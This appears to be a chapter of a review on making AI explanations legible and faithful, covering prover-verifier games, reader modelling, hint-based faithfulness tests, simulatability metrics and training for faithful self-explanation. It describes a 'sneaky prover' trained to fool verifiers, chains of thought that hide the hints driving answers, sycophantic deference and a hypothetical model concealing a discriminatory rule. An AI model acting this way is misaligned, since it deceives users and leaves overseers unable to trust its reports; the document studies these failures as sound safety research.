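A reader may also want to check whether an answer is right. An answer's *legibility* is how easily a less capable reader can follow and check it. In an early experiment from OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write legible solutions to grade-school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*).

Ordinary training can make a model's solutions less legible. In one experiment, a model rewarded only for correct final answers became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People checking these solutions under a time limit became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

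The remedy was a game between two models. The *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* scores how convincing they are. The prover has two roles, which it receives through its instructions. As the *helpful prover* it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and as the *sneaky prover* it should write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts anyway. The verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the system they are checking. Training goes in rounds:

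1. The verifier trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover trains against this verifier, sometimes in the helpful role and sometimes in the sneaky one.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky prover's most convincing errors, go into the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models then start again from their original state, so only the data carries over.

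The most successful reward compared each solution with the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If a solution was more convincing than average, the helpful prover gained points for a correct answer and lost them for a wrong one, while the sneaky prover's scoring was reversed. A solution less convincing than average received −1 whether or not it was correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness before convincingness, but the two roles then quickly developed different styles. They suspect that the verifier could tell the roles apart by style, without learning to find mistakes.

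The game is designed to produce two properties. *Completeness* means the helpful prover always finds a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could produce. Kirchner and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover can be any function, the game's equilibria are exactly the cases where both properties hold. Real language models don't meet these assumptions, so the experiments can only approach the two properties.

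The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot over the rounds. In an early round, it answered a question about leftover lemonade by speculating about the seller's relatives and lack of direction. In a later one, it worked out how much paint two flatmates needed, and every step looked orderly, but it gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Its answer was therefore four tins instead of three, and $100 per flatmate instead of $75. The verifier also improved, and new provers trained only to fool it needed more and more training to succeed.

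Training worked when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, with about a thousandth of the computation used in its initial training. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool in later rounds, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases.

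To find out whether people benefited, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions as correct or incorrect, with at most 45 seconds for each and no feedback on their answers. After removing four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, and far more of them were correct.

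The human results for the sneaky prover are weaker. People seemed to get worse at catching its errors over the rounds, but this was a pilot with ten contractors. They all saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend.

The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. It solved about 60% of the problems, while the other model solved about 80%, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

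Surprisingly, training against a small model helped people, which is the best evidence here that a machine can stand in for a human reader during training. But the result covers only one type of easy, fairly standard problem, and training required problems with known answers. The study also tested whether contractors could check solutions, not whether they could learn the method and solve a new problem. Legibility also doesn't imply faithfulness. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a legible solution lets readers check the answer regardless of how the model reached it.

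### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose because the prover had to use the same chain of thought both to find the answer and to convince the reader. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite its solution. They also worried that training a chain of thought to look good could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee first trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A *translator* rewrote the solver's solution for a small verifier and was penalized if the final answer changed. A sneaky translator argued for wrong answers, and the researchers gave it the correct answer so that it could avoid that answer without having to solve the problem. The solver and translator were based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

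| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, so a translation could pass their test while giving reasons unrelated to the solver's.

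The comparison with the ordinary game may exaggerate the benefit, because the prover in that game had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its low accuracy. They also did not test legibility with people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but a shorter solution can be harder to check.

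Another difficulty arises when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. The translator must keep the solver's answer, so in the theoretical version of the game it has to make the best possible case for a wrong one. Kim and Lee rely on the verifier to reject the result. In their experiments they subtracted points for especially convincing defences of wrong answers, but an unconvincing translation lost even more points, so training still favoured fairly convincing ones. A person reading such a translation would have to be as hard to fool as the verifier, and the experiment doesn't show whether people are.

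Separating discovery from explanation is still attractive for findings that already exist. The system that made the discovery can use whatever method works best, and researchers can train different translators for different readers without retraining that system. But each translator needs a realistic reader to train against, and a small verifier represents only one kind of reader.

### Do models have a usable picture of the reader?

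A good teacher works out what a learner is missing and chooses the lesson accordingly. Reasoning about what someone else knows or thinks is called mentalising. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on a task that researchers had previously used with people.

The learner in this task moves down a network of circles and collects the points in each one. It knows only some of the connections and takes the best route it knows. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and may reveal one connection. In one example from the instructions, the learner passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. The second of these also connects to a circle worth 3. The learner would have gone there if it had known the connection, so the teacher can infer that it didn't. Revealing that connection raises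 the total to 6, while revealing a connection to a circle worth nothing would not help.

An ideal teacher considers every set of connections *K* that the learner might know and picks the connection *x* with the highest expected gain:

gain(*x*) = Σ *P*(*K* | the learner's route) × [score(*K* with *x*) − score(*K*)]

This is the earlier formula for a teacher that is unsure about its reader, but with points instead of test success. It leaves out reading effort because every lesson consists of one connection.

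Harootonian and colleagues compared each model's choices with those of the ideal teacher and of simpler strategies, such as always revealing the connection between the circles with the most points. The ideal teacher best explained most models' choices. People were more divided, with one group reasoning about the learner and another relying on shortcuts. The networks that were hard for people were also hard for most models.

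Good choices do not prove that the models represented what the learner knew. Harootonian and colleagues warn that a model could have learned a sophisticated shortcut that maps routes and points to good advice. They propose testing models on networks where such shortcuts fail and with learners who behave in unfamiliar ways.

The researchers also tested an exercise meant to improve the teaching. Before each lesson in a training phase, some models had to mark three connections that the learner probably did not know. People who did this exercise taught better, and continued to do so after it stopped. The models marked sensible connections, but their later teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Developers therefore can't assume that telling a model to think about the reader first will improve its explanations, even if its description of the reader is reasonable.

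The network task gives a model nearly everything it needs to know about the learner. An explainer usually knows much less about its real readers and has to rely on a general sense of what people find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found that models were poor at this. They asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of more than 4,000 exam questions and compared the estimates with real students' results. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admissions test. The models had the correct answers, so they only had to judge how hard each question was.

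The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 if the models put the questions in the same order as the students' results and 0 if there is no relation. The average correlation was 0.28, with the highest for SAT mathematics (0.41) and the lowest for the medical exam (0.13). GPT-4.1 had the highest overall correlation, at 0.44, while the newer and more capable GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The models' rankings were closer to one another than to the students' results, so their errors were partly systematic. Advanced models also tended to underestimate how hard the questions were. An explainer with this bias would leave out steps that a novice needs, which was the worse mistake in the invented chess example.

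Li and colleagues call the underlying problem the curse of knowledge. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for humans, 70.4% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models. A question that nearly every model gets right offers few clues about where a student would go wrong. The models' difficulty ratings also barely tracked their own errors. For a random pair of questions, one that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the chance that the model rated the first as harder was only 56%, where 50% is guessing.

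Asking a model to play a weak student did not solve the problem, because its accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5, for example, answered 92.4% of the SAT mathematics questions correctly as itself and 91.4% as a weak student. Averaging the difficulty estimates a model gave in different roles helped more, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to noise cancelling out, because the individual roles had inconsistent effects.

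These results concern models from 2025 and earlier, and Li and colleagues only gave them instructions. Showing the models real students' mistakes or training them on records of students' answers might work better. Still, the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is a reason to doubt that a more capable model will automatically understand its readers better.

The two studies are compatible. Harootonian and colleagues gave the models evidence about a particular learner, in a setting with simple rules, and most of the models used it well. Li and colleagues gave models only a general label, such as "weak student", and the models could do little with it. A sensible explainer would therefore collect evidence about the actual reader, most easily by asking them, instead of imagining one.

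### Building a picture of the reader in conversation

Kim and colleagues, whose imagined chess tutor would introduce new concepts under made-up names, also propose something more general, which they call *agentic interpretability*. A model would hold a conversation with a person, form a picture of what they know and misunderstand, and use it to help them understand the model. It could also offer a clarification or suggest something to explore, without being asked, when the person's replies showed a gap. The picture might be implicit in the conversation's text, or the model might keep an organised record of what the person had understood.

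The argument for this approach is that a model giving a single explanation, without information about its reader, can succeed only by luck or by writing so much that everyone finds something useful. In the earlier formula, each reply from the reader changes the estimated probability that they are a novice or an expert, and the model can use the new estimate in its next explanation. Kim and colleagues also regard improving people's understanding of the model along the way as a goal in itself.

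Some readers will object that a conversation leaves nothing for others to examine. A diagram of a network's computation looks the same to everyone, so people can argue about whether it is right. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end of the conversation, like the minutes of a meeting, which people could check and correct.

Kim and colleagues accept that evaluation is the main difficulty, as it would be for the chess tutor. Researchers can't easily change one factor in a conversation while keeping everything else the same, and small changes in wording can lead a model to say very different things. They propose measuring results, such as whether the person can predict how the model would apply a concept to new examples. If nobody can ask the model for the right answer, researchers could check whether the person gets better at the task, for instance whether a chess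 player's rating rises.

During development, Kim and colleagues would use other language models in place of people, because studies with people are slow and expensive. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that this could mislead developers, since a model that cannot convincingly simulate a weak student may succeed with explanations that would confuse a real beginner. Developers could use simulated readers to discard explanations that fail even with a capable reader, but they would have to test the rest with real learners.

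Kim and colleagues compare models that cannot account for their own behaviour to native speakers, who can form correct sentences but struggle to state the rules. They hope that a person's questions and hypothetical cases could help both the person and the model work out the answer, but they have not tested this.

The approach also assumes that the model cooperates. In 2025, Kim and colleagues thought that most advanced models did not yet show severe and open deception, and wanted researchers to learn from them while that was the case. They accept that conversation may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives successfully, and recommend examining its internal computation when the stakes are high. An accurate picture of the reader would make deception easier, because the model could better judge which false explanation that person was likely to accept. For such cases, Kim and colleagues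 suggest combining the two approaches by altering a model's activations while talking to it and asking it to explain the effects as they appear. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with changes that the researchers had made and could measure.

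## Measuring whether a self-explanation is faithful

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a model's answer, so they test the faithfulness of its self-explanation indirectly. One approach is to plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. Another is to use the explanation to predict the model's other answers and see whether the predictions are correct.

### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

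Young's own version works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, Young concludes that the hint influenced it.
4. A judge, usually another language model, checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

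The score is the share of switched answers for which the model acknowledges the hint. Young tested 12 models with public parameters on 498 questions, and their scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those in which the model was told it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

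The score also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge of whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which gave an acknowledgement rate of 69.7%. A second method counted any chain of thought that contained a telltale phrase as an acknowledgement, sent only the rest to a panel of models, and gave 82.6% for the same cases. For the professor hints, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%, presumably because a model can mention the professor without acknowledging that it relied on the professor's opinion.

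Measured faithfulness also depends on whether the judge reads the chain of thought or the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Why hint tests are not enough

A hint test only works on models whose answers change in response to hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models stop falling for hints as they improve, leaving the test with little to measure. They point out that Anthropic said in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness. However, Young's hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model, although they were more explicit than those in earlier tests. Even a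 model that acknowledged every planted hint might explain its answers badly when no hint is planted.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also object that the test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Every explanation leaves things out, and the hint may be one of them. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had contributed to them even though it did not mention the hint.

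Zaman and Srivastava also had the models explain the same answer many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. With hints hidden in the formatting, extra attempts made little difference. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

Sampling many explanations does not help a reader who receives only one. If a model mentions the hint in one explanation out of five, the chance that at least one of 16 independent explanations mentions it is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%, but four out of five readers would not learn about the hint. The three-dots test can also miss unfaithful explanations, because a chain of thought can be necessary for an answer and still misstate the reason for it. But Zaman and Srivastava are right that one omission doesn't make the rest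 of an explanation false, so a test should also give credit for what an explanation gets right.

### Predicting the model's other answers

An explanation of one answer usually implies something about others. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test based on this idea. The test measures *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict from a model's explanation how it will answer counterfactual versions of the original question.

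1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another language model writes related questions that the explanation seems to cover.
3. An observer works out from the explanation how the model would answer each one, and sets aside any question for which the explanation implies no answer.
4. The researchers put the remaining questions to the model and count how often the observer was right.

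Chen and colleagues call the share of correct predictions the explanation's *precision*. They also measure its *generality*, which is higher when the questions it covers are more varied. The two were unrelated in their results, so explanations that covered more varied questions were no more likely to lead to correct predictions.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it was not. The explanation was sensible, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer a closely related question.

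On yes-or-no questions of this kind, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To check the method, Chen and colleagues made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. Different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.39, but with precision at only 0.01. Rewarding explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more predictive.

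But a precision of 80% is hard to interpret unless we know how well the observer would have done without the explanation. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, and an observer who knows the subject and assumes the model does too will usually do better.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne and colleagues therefore have an observer, called the *predictor*, make each prediction twice. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the changed question. The second time, it also sees the explanation. The difference in accuracy is the *simulatability gain*:

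gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. The *normalised simulatability gain* therefore divides the gain by the greatest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79. The gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A value of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means that it did not help, and a negative value means that it made the predictions worse.

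The division also magnifies noise. A chance difference of one point in accuracy with the explanation shifts the normalised gain by about 3 points when accuracy without the explanation is 0.70, and by 20 points when it is 0.95.

### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, including several of the most capable at the time of the tests in January 2026. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets contain records of people, and the models had to predict, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh contains dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The researchers used five language models as predictors and averaged their results.

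Every model's explanations helped. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, as these examples show:

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

A model with 4 billion parameters scored highest. Very small models did poorly, but above a modest size, larger models were not clearly better. The subject mattered more, with an average normalised gain of 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, some models' explanations made predictions worse, and the normalised gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%.

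Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible score by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so randomness accounts for only a minority of the shortfall.

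To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Normalised gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with self-explanations in all five families, even when the outside model was stronger. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only recently joined, and Sonnet stressed her low salary for her age and education. When the researchers changed her record to show longer service and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when given that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when given the other model's.

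Mayne and colleagues see this advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, but it is small. For GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with outsiders', so outsiders' explanations gave almost nine-tenths of the benefit. The advantage also doesn't prove that a model observes its own computation. A model that tends to give weight to length of service may mention it in an explanation because of the same tendency, without any record of how it reached the answer.

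### When every predictor is misled

For each model, about 5% to 15% of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations *highly misleading*. They count an explanation even if the predictors were also wrong without it, so some of these cases may simply have been hard to predict.

In one of the car dilemmas, for example, a car that carries on will hit a barrier and kill the four people inside (two male doctors, a male executive and another man). If it swerves, it will kill four pedestrians who are crossing on a red light (two female doctors, a female executive and another woman). GPT-5.2 chose to carry on. Its explanation was that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving, and that a car should not deliberately hit pedestrians when it has an alternative.

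The researchers then swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. GPT-5.2's explanation does not depend on anyone's sex, so a reader would expect the same choice, but this time the model chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and also reversed its choice. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part, but the stated principle did not determine the choice.

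A single case like this doesn't show that models generally hide social bias. On the income questions, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the changed question altered a person's race, sex or age. On the breast cancer questions, they were 1.83 times as likely to mislead when the changed question altered whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble explaining how they use the features that matter to the task.

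### Choosing the questions and the predictor

A normalised gain means little unless the researchers choose the changed questions well. If they change only one thing at a time, they cannot test whether the explanation captures how factors interact. If the change is trivial, such as a random extra word, the answer will usually stay the same, and a predictor can do well by repeating the original answer.

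Questions can also be too far from the original. In one example from Chen and colleagues' method, a model answered that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. The new question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight to predict the answer, but the explanation does not include it. A wrong prediction would count against the explanation even if it described the model's reasoning accurately. Mayne and colleagues found that the normalised gain for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily as they allowed more features to differ.

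Changing a question can also create an impossible case. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that alters one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about such a patient is weak evidence of how it treats real ones. For the six datasets of personal records, they therefore took the changed question from another real record that differed in at most two features. This requires a large collection of similar cases, which a newly proved theorem, for example, doesn't have.

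The result also depends on the predictor:

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points and the others 11 or 12. The difference remains after normalising, as the last column (calculated from the two accuracies) shows. A predictor that already got every answer right would gain nothing from even the most faithful explanation. Scores are therefore comparable only between explanations tested with the same predictors, and people doing the predicting may gain more or less than any of these models.

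Explanations reduced one bias in the weaker predictors. When the model's answer had stayed the same, the three weakest predictors wrongly expected a change in 30% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 15% to 20% with it. An explanation could have this effect just by making the first answer sound firm, without revealing how the model reached it. The comparison with outside models' explanations is therefore essential, because those would also make predictors less likely to expect a change.

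### Comparing explanations with measured influences

Researchers can also find out what influenced an answer without asking the model. A *feature attribution* method changes parts of the input, observes how the output changes, and ranks the parts by their influence. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, turned such rankings into sentences and compared them with models' own explanations. They used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini had to predict each model's exact answer to the second question, and the explanations raised its accuracy by these amounts:

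| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The model's explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Pointing to one sentence helped more than the explanation a model wrote after answering. Single words gave too little context to be useful. When another model rewrote the attribution results more fluently, the gain was only about 2 points, so fluency didn't help here.

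The chain of thought appears to give by far the largest gain, but much of that gain has little to do with self-knowledge. When Hong and Roth used Llama 3's chain of thought to predict the *other* models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama 3's own answers. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. The chain of thought included this fact, and GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Knowing this fact helps anyone answer the question, regardless of what happens inside the model.

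Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking to Hong and Roth for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to users gave higher normalised gains than their chains of thought. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Mayne and colleagues asked each model to list the most important factors, then changed a few features of the same case. Hong and Roth randomly picked a second question about the same passage, so notes about the passage were often more useful than a reason for the first answer.

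### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing tests of faithfulness suit language models. Many change the input and assume that the model will answer similar inputs in a similar way. But a model may change its answer because of a missing comma, or give different answers to an identical question. It may also keep its answer after researchers remove the relevant words, because it is relying on what it learned in training. They want researchers to consider also whether explanations are *actionable*, meaning that they help people make better decisions and take effective action. A doctor, for instance, could weigh a model's explanation as an argument for or against a diagnosis, instead of reading it as a report on the model.

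Mayne and colleagues' design addresses some of these criticisms. They used real cases and estimated how much randomness matters. They also tested three wordings of the instructions, which gave Qwen 3 32B similar normalised gains of between 26% and 30%. However, their main results are based on one answer per question.

People also need explanations to help them predict what a model will do. A doctor who has seen a model's diagnosis of one patient has to decide whether to rely on the model for the next, and an explanation that helps the doctor predict the model's answer is useful for that decision. The gain therefore already measures part of what Herrewijnen and colleagues are asking for, though not whether the diagnosis is right or whether the doctor treats the patient better. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't propose giving up on faithfulness, since they accept that nobody can safely act on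 an unfaithful explanation.

### Prediction is not mechanism

Mayne and colleagues treat an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's behavior. This is a weaker standard than requiring the explanation to correctly report what drove the answer. A reader who believed Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 could still predict its answers to other sums perfectly. Hong and Roth likewise warn that an explanation can improve predictions without being faithful to the model's algorithm.

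A low gain also does not prove that an explanation is false, because the predictor may have been unable to use it. Researchers have to intervene in the computation, for instance by altering activations, to find out whether an explanation describes the mechanism.

The gain is also an average over the cases that researchers thought to include. Mayne and colleagues warn that this average may give too little assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open whether their results would hold for a model with a reason to misreport. Suppose a model's explanation is that it judges loan applications by income and debt, which is true except that it rejects everyone from one town. The explanation will predict the model's decisions perfectly unless a test question moves an applicant to that town.

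## Training a model to explain its own behaviour

Developers can turn the prediction test into a training signal. They reward explanations that help an observer predict the model's other answers, and don't need to know the true cause of any answer. Most methods follow roughly the same loop:

1. Take a question and make a changed version of it, for instance by removing a hint.
2. Run the model on both versions and record whether its answer changes.
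3. Collect the model's explanation of its answer to the original question.
4. Score the explanation by how well it predicts the answer to the changed version.
5. Train the model to make high-scoring explanations more likely, then repeat the loop with the updated model.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) was an early attempt to train a model to write explanations that helped a second model predict the first model's answer to the same question. The training also penalised explanations that gave the answer away, as Cetin and colleagues later did with their teacher model. Having the second model predict the answer to a changed question largely avoids this problem, because the original answer doesn't determine the new one.

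The simplest reward depends only on whether the explanation mentions the right thing. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts either a random word or a phrase giving the user's opinion into a question. The model gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed its answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Rewarding only mentions would teach the model to list everything. But if insertions change only one answer in ten, a model that never mentions them still gets the reward nine times in ten. The paper's main test gives such a model no credit, because it measures the correlation, over a whole dataset, between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. The paper reports that this correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664.

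Developers can also construct good explanations and train the model to imitate them. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a feature attribution method to find the single word in each text that most influenced the model's answer, and trained the model to name it. When a 13-billion-parameter model judged whether short texts were positive or negative, blanking the word it named changed its answer in 14.0% of cases before training and 25.5% afterwards. The constructed explanations passed this test only 30.4% of the time, presumably because a single word rarely decides the answer. Models trained to name important words also got better at editing a sentence to reverse their own answer, so they had learned more than the format of the explanations they were trained on.

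### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the loop to chains of thought, mainly those of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They used two kinds of changed question. In one, the changed version drops a hint that was in the original, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least where the original asked for the most. They kept only related questions on which the model and the predictor disagreed about the right answer, so that the predictor could not succeed just by giving its own answer.

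A chain of thought passes if a predictor that has read it correctly predicts the model's answer to the changed question. When one fails, the model rewrites it, for instance to state outright that the hint influenced the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that passes. Training then minimises

loss = −*R* log *P*(passing) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *P*(failing))

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to a chain of thought together with its answer. The first term makes passing chains more likely and the second makes failing ones less likely. The weight *R* depends on whether the chain helped or misled the predictor, compared with seeing the answer alone.

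In one test question, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had said he was saving. The hint is that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model argued that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but would adjust its response to the user's view. It still answered no. Hase and Potts intended the training to make the model reveal its deference in its chain of thought, not to make it less deferential.

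Their main score for hints is

√(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

so a predictor that never suspects a hint scores zero, however rare influence is. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers caught rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Across four datasets the score rose by 31 to 48 points, and Hase and Potts give 35 points as the headline figure. The predictor did about equally well as before when it saw only the answers, so the improvement came from the chains of thought.

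The reported gain on the related questions was 2 points, but part of it was unrelated to explanation. On two of the four datasets, predictions improved because the model's answers became more consistent. On the other two, the advantage of reading the chain of thought grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other.

The rewriting step suggests why the two results differ so much. A chain of thought that omits a hint needs one more sentence to pass, and nearly all of those rewrites passed. In the test with related questions, the chain has to show how the model would reason about a different question, and only 70% to 80% of those rewrites passed, even with ten attempts.

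Where rewriting works, it is much faster than reinforcement learning alone. With hints on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach the same score. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting kept it about the same, at 133.

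### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

If an explanation and a behaviour disagree, a developer can change either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, built a method that does both. It samples an explanation and a behaviour separately, so that the model produces neither with the other in view, and scores how well they agree. It then combines two losses:

loss = *λ* × (behaviour loss) + (1 − *λ*) × (explanation loss)

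With *λ* = 0, training targets only the explanations, and with *λ* = 1 only the behaviour. A value of 0.5 changes both.

Pres and colleagues first tested explanation training on a task with exact answers. They trained a model to write out sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For half the coins, the training data also stated the bias. For the other half, the model could produce realistic flips but could not state the bias accurately. Its guesses fitted its own flips worse than a constant guess would have (an *R*² of −0.23, where 1 is a perfect fit). The researchers then rewarded the model for stating biases that matched its own flips on 40 of these 50 coins. *R*² rose to 0.65 on those 40 and to 0.64 on the ten held-back coins. A model trained directly on the true biases of the 40 coins scored 0.62 on the same ten, so rewarding the model for matching its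 own flips worked about as well.

The second task was about refusing requests. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe in two or three sentences how it handled a category of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. A jury of language models with conflicting ethical outlooks judged whether its replies followed the stated rule. To test the result, the researchers had Google's Gemini write requests that the model should refuse under its own rule. The model refused 36% of these before explanation training and 92% afterwards. Behaviour training instead made the model safer, reducing the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%.

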